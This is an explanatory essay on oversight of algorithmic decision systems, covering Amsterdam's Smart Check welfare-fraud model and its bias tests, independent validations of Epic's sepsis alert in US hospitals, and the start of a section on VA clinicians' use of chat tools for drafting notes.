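The designers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnicity. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (May 2022) warns that using sensitive information in a model, such as age or gender, often causes bias. That same month, the city's first bias test showed that leaving such information out was not enough to prevent bias.

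One likely reason was the training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had been too quick to find fault with one group, the model could learn to do the same by using other traits that members of the group shared.

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes four ways to compare how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

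| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share flagged among applicants who did not warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, while Dutch applicants fared worse on the fourth because a flag on a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14 percent more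 likely than women.

The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few public bodies do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data, changing how much each past case counted. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western applicants' traits and errors. In further tests, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost disappeared, although men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also measured a 20 percent improvement in accuracy over caseworkers.

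The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, did not. He pointed out that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or those in certain postal codes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

The people Smart Check would score had asked the city to stop the project before the first bias test. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their representatives, first heard about the plan in the fall of 2021. Its criticism persuaded the city to remove age and reduce the number of variables. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It considered scoring every applicant disproportionate because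 only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The council could influence the design but could not stop the project, and the city continued.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved the system. Later research partly supports him. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a summary of a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions, reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly. The council may still have been right to object. It may have opposed any use of such a system, in which case no improvement would have changed its mind.

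### How fixing one gap can widen another

Reweighting by nationality can make a model less fair in another respect, even if the total number of wrong flags stays the same. Suppose 400 applicants are split into four groups of 100.

| Group | Wrongly flagged before reweighting | Wrongly flagged after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, no children | 8 | 8 |
| Dutch, with children | 12 | 22 |
| Non-Dutch, no children | 18 | 10 |
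| Non-Dutch, with children | 22 | 20 |
| **All Dutch** | 20 of 200 (10%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| **All non-Dutch** | 40 of 200 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| **All without children** | 26 of 200 (13%) | 18 of 200 (9%) |
| **All with children** | 34 of 200 (17%) | 42 of 200 (21%) |

Reweighting eliminates the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, but the gap between people with and without children grows from 4 points to 12. An auditor who compared only nationalities would miss this increase. Both changes could happen if the retrained model relied less on a trait common among migrants and more on one common among parents.

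Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents in Amsterdam were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that reweighting widened the difference. The city's bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

Different measures of fairness can also conflict for the same two groups. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A need investigating, but only 30 of 100 in group B. The model finds 80 percent of them in each group and wrongly flags 10 other people in each. The false positive share, meaning the percentage of all applicants who are wrongly flagged, is 10 percent in both groups. But 10 of the 50 flags in group A are wrong (20 percent), compared with 10 of the 34 in group B (29 percent). A more accurate model can improve several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict a little when it compares this to a game of whack-a-mole in which improving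 one measure always worsens another. But if the groups differ in how many people need investigating, no realistic model will satisfy every measure, and somebody has to choose between them.

### The pilot on live applications

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023, though accounts differ on the exact months. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, lists four goals: to detect more unlawful applications, reduce the proportion of false positives, reduce bias, and make the process more transparent. The goals did not include a figure for the largest gap between groups that the city would tolerate.

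| Who screened the applications | Who was more likely to get a wrong flag |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Women; Dutch nationals |
| Original model | Men; non-Dutch and especially non-Western nationals |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Men; parents; little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women (by 22 percent); Dutch nationals; parents |

The bias had reappeared in the opposite direction. According to Lighthouse, the model also increased the number of investigations, which the city had wanted to reduce, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than caseworkers' flags.

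The city gives a much more favorable account on its platform. It says that in the final evaluation the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. If the model flagged more people and was right about as often as before, it must have produced more false positives. The two accounts therefore cannot both be correct if they used the same definitions and baseline. Lighthouse's account is better documented because Lighthouse published its code and the totals for each group, but those totals came from the city, which could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

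The training data explained some of the poor performance. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. A model trained on such a sample will overestimate how many people need investigation, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it. The new bias was harder to explain, and a different threshold might not have removed it.

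Part of the bias may also have been due to chance. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. That is a difference of about 22 percent, but a gap at least this large would arise about 15 percent of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. If it wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the difference would also be about 22 percent, but chance would produce such a gap only about once in 200 pilots. The percentage alone therefore doesn't show whether the model was biased. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that it was not discriminating, which is a weaker claim than saying that it was.

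Comparing the model with caseworkers over the same period would have helped, but the city may not have done so. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the old screening, which made the comparison impossible. The city could have randomly assigned half of the applications to caseworkers and compared the results.

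### Patterns that a reviewer could not see in one file

An employee making the first check on a flagged application might find an innocent explanation for a woman's three recorded addresses and clear her. The review would have worked for her, but the employee could not tell from her file that the model wrongly flags women 22 percent more often than men. Even after a hundred files, the employee would not know how many women had applied or how many men with similar records the model had not flagged.

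Showing the employee how the model reached the score would not solve this. Each of the 15 contributions could look reasonable, since having several addresses may be associated with errors. The unfairness is in how often the combination flags people from one group who have done nothing wrong, and an auditor can measure that only with the outcomes of many cases and information about who the applicants were. The auditor therefore needs to know applicants' nationality, even though it may need to be hidden from the reviewer.

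Careful reviewers can still reduce the harm. If the first employee clears every wrong flag, innocent applicants face a delay instead of an investigation. But the published totals do not show how well this check worked, because they combine wrong flags that the first employee caught with those that led to a full investigation.

The auditor's figures also depend on the reviewers, because staff decide which flags were wrong. The city acknowledged that these labels were open to subjective interpretation. If staff were slightly harsher on non-Dutch applicants and found something to investigate in doubtful files that they would let pass for a Dutch person, they would record fewer wrong flags for non-Dutch applicants, and the model would appear biased against the Dutch. There is no evidence that this happened in Amsterdam, but it could produce the pattern that the city found both in its caseworkers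 and in the pilot. To test for it, two people could independently label a sample of files with names and nationalities removed.

Human decisions can also follow patterns that an official reading a single well-argued decision would have no reason to suspect. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that, according to an internal analysis at the UWV, a national benefits agency, its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had had the analysis since the previous December. In the district that includes Amsterdam, people with non-Dutch surnames accounted for 44 percent of the files but 74 percent of the fines, according to figures from the newspaper AD in Joop's *Grove discriminatie bij UWV, cliënten vaker en zwaarder gestraft*. If the fines came from those files, the unit fined them about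 3.6 times as often per file as everyone else. Differences in the seriousness of the cases might explain part of this gap.

### Did the project fail, or did oversight work?

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." De Koning and others on the team had wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model. The council agreed with the alderman's decision in April 2024.

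Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that the system failed despite all the effort put into it. This is a fair verdict on the model, which did not achieve its main aims. The city spent an estimated €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact people personally.

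The pilot served its purpose, because it showed whether the model worked before the city had spent years using it on every applicant. Amsterdam found one bias in testing and a different one in live use, and acted on both. Its institutional oversight worked, compared with that in Rotterdam and France. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

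It worked late, however. Members of the city council learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of development, and IJmker felt that the city was informing them rather than consulting them. The Participation Council had already raised the possibility of discrimination. Following its advice would have spared the city most of the testing and the applicants the pilot, though the city would also have learned less about its caseworkers.

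Critics such as de Zwart think the city should never have started, because it used data about people's past to judge conduct that nobody can predict. Van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International* that the organization wants a ban on government risk-profiling algorithms and wants public bodies to stop using them in the meantime. The pilot could not refute this position, because the city would still have scored every welfare applicant even if the wrong flags had been evenly distributed. But the pilot also does not prove that such models must discriminate, because Amsterdam tested one design, with a badly chosen threshold, for a few months.

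Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objected that by stopping, the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. In October 2023, a month before the decision, the city executive had accepted in a reply to its audit office that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie on rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

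The city also held the model to a standard that its caseworkers could not have met. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the alderman stopped the project because the city could not be *certain* of preventing unintended discrimination. No test on 1,600 applications could provide certainty, and a larger one could only have reduced the doubt. A stricter standard for software is justified because one faulty model affects every applicant in the same way, while caseworkers' prejudices differ and may partly cancel out, but this does not justify leaving the caseworkers unexamined.

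### Why Amsterdam could stop

Stopping was relatively easy because the city had tried the model on a limited number of applications for only a few months, and it still employed caseworkers who knew how to screen without it. Stopping becomes harder the longer a model is in use. In Allegheny County, for example, some screeners have never worked without the score.

Amsterdam had also built Smart Check itself, so it did not have to compensate a supplier or protect trade secrets. Its own staff could retrain the model, and they ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals when privacy law prevented the city from giving Lighthouse the applicants' data. Such access is rare, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's system, notes comparatively few independent evaluations of deployed systems in employment and welfare.

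The city had publicly stated its goals and claimed that the model treated groups more equally than staff did, so it was difficult to ignore a result that contradicted them. After the childcare-benefits scandal, ignoring it would also have been politically dangerous. Groot Wassink said that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify and that other parties would have rightly criticized him. An alderman in a country without such a scandal might have given the team its 12 months. It is impossible to tell from one case which of these circumstances was decisive.

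Amsterdam's testing and its decision to stop are not typical even of the Netherlands. In Utrecht, an audit summarized in Gemeente Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025) found that the city had a policy on algorithms but mostly did not follow up or monitor the risks. The national benefits agency still uses an algorithm in which government auditors found serious flaws in May 2025, and has not entered it in the public register, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). The agency has used it since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay large amounts of childcare benefit and offer them help. The auditors worried that fraud investigators could read the notes from the agency's conversations with these parents. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, most of whom the agency had found through the algorithm. Switching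 it off would deprive some parents of support. Amsterdam did not face this problem because it had never depended on Smart Check.

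## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals: many warnings and uneven local testing

Unlike Amsterdam with Smart Check, many American hospitals depend on their software, which they use to predict sepsis. Hundreds of them had switched on the most common program, the Epic Sepsis Model, before independent researchers published a test of it. Clinicians can ignore a warning or treat a patient who never triggered one, an authority that Australia's aged-care assessors lack. But most warnings are false, so a nurse who has checked seven patients and found no sepsis has some reason to delay checking the eighth.

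### From a blood test to an alert

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 1.7 million adult hospitalizations for sepsis a year in the United States and a 4 percent rise in mortality for each hour treatment is delayed. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. Its early signs, such as a fever, a fast pulse or confusion, also occur in many other illnesses. "We still miss a lot of patients with sepsis," the intensive-care doctor Tom Valley said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

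Epic Systems sells electronic health records, the software in which hospital staff enter test results, orders and notes, and supplies prediction models that run inside it. When a patient comes to the hospital with pneumonia, for example, the sepsis model uses her temperature, pulse and blood tests to recalculate her risk every 15 or 20 minutes on a scale from 0 to 100. If the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital, an alert goes to a nurse, a doctor or a special team, depending on the hospital. Whoever receives it has to look at the patient, judge whether sepsis is likely, and either start tests and treatment or dismiss the alert.

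The first version of the model, released in 2018, was a logistic regression, a statistical formula with fixed weights. Epic built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hospitals had a reason to want such a tool because federal agencies judge them partly on sepsis. The model was easy to switch on because it came with software they already had.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

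In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they called the first independent validation, Fierce Healthcare reported. They examined 38,455 hospitalizations at the university's medical center between December 2018 and October 2019, and counted a score of 6 or more as a sepsis alert.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
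| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 percent. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 were correct, a positive predictive value of 12 percent. A clinician would therefore have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation gives 15, but the totals support eight, as does the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

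Most of the 843 patients with sepsis who had an alert did not need it, because clinicians gave 660 of them antibiotics before sepsis set in or within three hours afterwards. The other 183 did not get timely antibiotics. They made up one in 38 of all patients with alerts. Over the 319 days of the study, about 150 patients a week reached the alert threshold, but only about four of them had sepsis and were treated late.

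The 7 percent that the researchers reported is the 183 patients' share of all sepsis cases, not of the cases that clinicians missed. According to Healthcare Innovation, 60 percent of the sepsis patients without an alert still received timely antibiotics, so about 684 did not. Adding the 183 gives roughly 867 patients treated late, of whom the model had flagged 21 percent. That is still a poor result for a program meant to find the patients whom doctors overlook. The 183 is also only a rough measure of what the alerts could have achieved. Some of those alerts may have come too late to help, while other alerts may have prompted clinicians to treat a few of the 660 flagged patients who received timely antibiotics.

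Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that Michigan's threshold was low. The company said a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", while a higher one would produce fewer false alarms for ordinary doctors and nurses. This is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more sepsis cases, and the model was already missing two out of three. Michigan's threshold was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended.

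Epic and the Michigan team disagreed about the model's accuracy mostly because they defined sepsis differently. Epic's documents gave an area under the curve (the measure of ranking that researchers also used for VioGén) of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan team found 0.63. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. Singh did not think the company's calculation was wrong, but predicting sepsis when clinicians already recognize it is of little use at the bedside.

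### Scores that rose after doctors became suspicious

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. At 12:15 the model registers the order and its score rises. At two o'clock the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who counts every score before two o'clock will credit the model with warning nearly two hours early, even though the doctor had already ordered treatment when the score rose.

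Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered by recalculating the first version's accuracy at three cut-off points, using 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan.

| Which scores count | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
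| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria *and* before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row describes the situation in which an alert would be most useful, and there the model did no better than chance. The test is a little harsh, because clinicians also order fluids or a lactate test (a blood test that helps detect sepsis) for other reasons, so some of the scores that the researchers left out may have come before any real suspicion of sepsis. The record also contains less information early in a hospital stay. Still, the drop is large, and it makes an alert less useful to a reviewer. In Allegheny County, screeners could correct the risk score because they had information from the call that the model lacked. The sepsis score partly reflected what clinicians already suspected,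 so it was a weak independent check on their judgment.

### A better model that still raises many false alarms

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled independent tests of Epic's models and put the sepsis model's area under the curve at 0.65, well below Epic's range. That result rests on only three studies, two of which used overlapping periods at the same Michigan hospital. The third covered nine hospitals in one network, where the area under the curve ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with cancer or several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in patients who are already very sick.

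Epic objected in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that the review mostly covered its first-generation models, which is correct for sepsis. In 2022, the company released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses machine learning to combine many small decision trees. A hospital can retrain it on its own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this second version, reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own data. To compare the systems fairly, they set the threshold at each so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

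| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to assess per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out because no reliable score was possible in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

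The new version of the sepsis alert performed better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who developed sepsis) was between 7 and 14 percent. Even at the new version's best site, about three in four flagged patients did not develop sepsis.

These results also show why a hospital cannot simply adopt another's settings. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60 percent of its cases, so it would have caught far fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. Better ranking also does not guarantee fewer false alarms. MetroHealth had the highest area under the curve but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. When fewer patients have sepsis, a larger share of the alerts will be wrong.

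The last row also matters because Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour. They did this because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour if the patient has no blood count yet. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model caught 60 percent of the remaining 70 percent, it gave usable warning of about 42 percent of all cases, which a manager who reads "60 percent" in a summary could easily overlook.

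The test is also partly circular. Researchers count a patient as having a suspected infection if clinicians ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. If an alert prompts a cautious doctor to do both for a patient with some other organ problem, the false alarm may count as a correct prediction. Sepsis that nobody treated is not counted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the risk but note that the rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the hospitals changed models, which suggests that the effect was small.

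Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, avoided most of this problem by running the second version without showing clinicians its scores. The model scored patients every 15 minutes between March and August 2024. Dutta and colleagues then compared the scores for 198,494 encounters with three common definitions of sepsis. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. They measured the model's accuracy under the definition used to train it. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82 percent of cases but flagged 21 percent of all encounters, and only 11 percent of its flags were correct. No threshold raised the share of correct flags above 50 percent.

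Dutta and colleagues also tested whether the second version still depended on clinicians' suspicions. The area under the curve held up when they removed scores that followed an order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they removed those that followed a lactate test. Their conclusion that the model did not lose much accuracy before treatment is therefore slightly too strong, although 0.75 is still far better than the 0.47 that Kamran and colleagues found for the older model.

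### Alert fatigue and the trouble with muting

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that follows when most warnings need no action. The Michigan researchers inferred heavy alert fatigue from the number of alerts, but they did not measure whether clinicians had stopped responding. Such measurements are rare, and researchers do not agree on how to define alert fatigue. The most useful sign would be a lasting fall in the share of alerts that get an appropriate response. Override rates, including the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, are weak evidence by themselves.

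A nurse tired by frequent alerts may ignore the correct ones along with the false ones. This is close to the opposite of automation bias, which is a greater worry when radiologists read images with a computer's marks in view. Of the four conditions of effective oversight, the alerts weaken self-control, even in a nurse who is well trained and intends to do the job well. Clinicians who follow every alert, on the other hand, will order needless tests and antibiotics.

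The ratio of false alerts to true ones depends on how researchers count them. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area, where the second version ran silently and without local adjustment. They found 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospitalization once, and 24 when they checked the score every hour and looked for sepsis within the next eight hours. The hourly count is closer to a nurse's experience, because one patient can set off the same warning repeatedly.

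Hospitals often respond by muting further alerts about a patient for several hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alerts, and they recommend muting. But Tuttle and colleagues found that it lowered the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, and that muting then hides the warning that would have come in time.

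Both findings are probably right. Muting reduces interruptions but also removes some useful alerts. The loss at Tufts may be larger than elsewhere because the hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients. A hospital that wants to mute alerts could first test the effect on its own stored scores. It could also mute them only until the patient's condition changes, such as when the score rises by a set amount, instead of for a fixed time.

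### Giving somebody the job of responding

Even an accurate alert helps patients only if staff act on it. At two emergency departments for children, an alert from a vendor's model interrupted the nurse's work and prompted staff to call a "sepsis huddle", a short meeting about the patient. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared 741 sepsis cases from before this change with 1,114 from after it. The model was less accurate than the vendor had reported, but children received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. Antibiotics came 10 minutes sooner, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6.1 percent (45 of 741) to 4.7 percent (52 of 1,114), but a change of that size could easily be chance.

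RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey sent alerts directly to its hospitals' rapid response teams, critical-care staff who come to the bedside. The alerts came from a different Epic model, which predicts general deterioration rather than sepsis in particular. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports 18 percent lower mortality. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, more cautiously describes an association and adds that the teams also made more visits. The extra visits may help patients even if the model is poor at selecting which patients need them.

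Duke Health in North Carolina uses its own machine-learning model, Sepsis Watch, to list emergency patients by risk on a separate screen. Rapid response nurses watch the list, review the records of high-risk patients and telephone the emergency doctor, who decides on treatment. The nurses then track whether tests have been done and antibiotics given. Busy emergency nurses therefore don't have to sort true alerts from false ones while looking after other patients, and the doctor hears from a colleague who has read the record and can answer questions. Managers also know who is responsible for noticing when a patient is still waiting.

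Sepsis Watch seems to work at other hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The area under the curve ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the four sites. These figures can't be fairly compared with the 0.82 for Epic's model at Michigan, because emergency patients are easier to rank than patients on wards. At Mass General Brigham, the second version of Epic's model scored 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care. Sepsis Watch also produces many false alarms. Its positive predictive value at Summa, averaged across possible thresholds, was roughly 18 to 25 percent.

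The Summa study tested the formula without the nurses. Its results give another hospital good reason to think the scores would be sound, but they do not show how many patients would benefit, or whether the scores would be of much use if nobody had time to watch them.

Evidence on patients' outcomes is scarce across the field. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that Epic's sepsis model improved them. In that before-and-after comparison, the odds of dying in the hospital of sepsis fell by 44 percent. However, the hospital identified its sepsis patients by billing codes, and the new alerts may have led staff to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if treatment had not changed.

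### Which hospitals test their software

In a 2024 national survey, 71 percent of American hospitals said they used predictive AI in their electronic records, up from 66 percent a year earlier. The term covered simple statistical models as well as machine learning. Hospitals that used such models were also asked how many they had evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Of these, tested all or most models for accuracy | Tested all or most for bias |
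|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 75% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% |

Belonging to a larger system made more difference to testing than a hospital's size did. Among independent hospitals that used predictive AI, fewer than half had tested most of their models for accuracy, and fewer than a third had tested most of them for bias. Independent hospitals are less likely to use predictive AI, so most of the hospitals with untested models may still belong to systems.

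Hospitals probably do less local validation than the table suggests. They were reporting on their own conduct, and only about half of those invited replied. A hospital could also answer yes because its parent system had tested the model somewhere else. Such a test is weak evidence that the model is accurate locally, since one model's accuracy varied so much across the nine networked hospitals. Fifteen percent of the hospitals with predictive AI did not know whether anyone had tested it for accuracy.

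Three out of four hospitals said that more than one person or body, such as an AI committee, department heads or a senior executive, was accountable for evaluating models. Having several reviewers can be useful, but each may assume that another has checked the sepsis threshold.

*AI Governance in Health Systems*, by Parker, Economou and Silcox, drew on conversations with American health systems that had set up processes for reviewing AI tools, and found the work resource-intensive everywhere. Some systems had review teams of one to three people. These teams sometimes concentrated on the developer's own performance figures, privacy, legal compliance and whether the software would run. They judged local performance from small pilots and staff impressions, or looked at it after launch. Better-resourced systems can do much more. Mass General Brigham matched the sepsis model's inputs to its own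 records, trained it on about 250,000 past encounters and then tested it silently for more than five months. An independent rural hospital may have nobody who could do this, or too few sepsis cases to learn much from trying.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model, but more than 100 organizations were still using the first. The first version may have lasted this long partly because hospitals that never measured its errors have little reason to hurry to replace it.

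### What the vendor knows and the clinician can check

A hospital depends on its vendor for facts it cannot easily find itself, including which patients' data the developers used to train the model, how they defined sepsis, and what the latest update changed. The Michigan researchers complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents", according to Fierce Healthcare. Epic replied that its customers' administrators could see the model's full formula and inputs, and that customers could read its accuracy figures on a company website.

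Epic's answer is partly reasonable, since the first version was not secret from hospitals that bought it. But outside researchers could not read the documents freely, and a hospital comparing products before signing a contract may have had trouble too. Access to a formula also does not show how it will perform on local patients. The vendor's figures can still be hard to establish. For the second version's accuracy in Epic's own tests, Wong and colleagues give an area under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86, citing a video call with two Epic employees, while Dutta and colleagues give 0.84 to 0.88.

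Independent testing is more important because Epic supplies the record system, builds models that run in it and controls how competing models connect to it. Singh compared this to a "walled-garden app store" whose owner also sells its own apps, and argued that Epic's models should therefore receive more scrutiny. A hospital unhappy with a sepsis alert can switch it off, but replacing the record system would be a huge undertaking. Even switching off the alert can seem risky once staff expect it. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

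Federal regulators have tried to get more of this information to users. Parker and colleagues report that health-technology officials issued a rule on what developers of certain predictive tools must disclose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but federal law excludes some decision-support software from that category if, among other conditions, a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. To support that review, the FDA recommends in nonbinding guidance from January 2026 that the software or its documentation describe in plain language the software's purpose, the information it uses, how its logic works, what data the developers relied on and how well it performed in testing.

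A sepsis alert fits this idea of review poorly. The second version of Epic's model combines small decision trees that draw on 66 features of the patient's record, and it has no short explanation that a nurse could check against the patient. She also has to act quickly, which is the purpose of the alert. In practice she will review the patient rather than the recommendation. This is sensible, but it means repeating most of the work of diagnosis for every false alarm.

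The vendor's documentation would not state how often a nurse should expect an alert to be correct. The positive predictive value, or the share of alerts that were correct, ranged from 13 to 26 percent at the four health systems in the 2026 study, and a hospital can learn its own figure only by testing locally. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, warned in 2024 that health systems would "end up holding the bag" when algorithms went wrong. Within the hospital, the nurse may be blamed, because the record can show that she dismissed an alert but not the string of false ones before it. A hospital that had done its own validation could at least print the result on the alert, so that she knew whether one in four such warnings on her ward had been right, or one in forty.

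## Chat tools in US veterans' hospitals: clinical use without clinical safeguards

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to more than nine million veterans, has no way to tell which medical notes its clinicians drafted with chat tools. It therefore cannot check how often the tools are right, as a hospital can with a sepsis model by counting the alerts and finding out how many were correct. VA clinicians can change or discard any draft, but they may not know when they should, since a fluent note gives no sign of what the tool left out.

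### From a prompt to the medical record

VA authorizes two general-purpose chat tools for use with patient information: VA GPT, which it built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Both use large language models, which are machine-learning systems that generate text in response to a written instruction, or prompt. A doctor might paste in the transcript of an appointment, ask for a progress note, read the draft and copy it into the patient's record.

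The department's librarians explained the tools' practical limits to staff in VA Library Network's *Intro to genAI and Prompt Engineering* (2025). A user could upload 20 PDF files at a time to VA GPT, but only three files a day to Copilot Chat. Neither tool searched the web, and VA GPT's information ended in October 2023, so a doctor who asked it about current treatment guidelines in late 2025 might have received advice two years out of date. VA has since enabled web search in Copilot Chat.

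Nobody knows how many clinicians use the tools for patient care. For *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), inspectors from the VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) looked for a measure and found none. They found an app in which employees shared prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 were for drafting clinical notes, 17 for summarizing patient care and 6 for other tasks. Enthusiasts chose to share these prompts, so they indicate what clinicians use the tools for but not how often.

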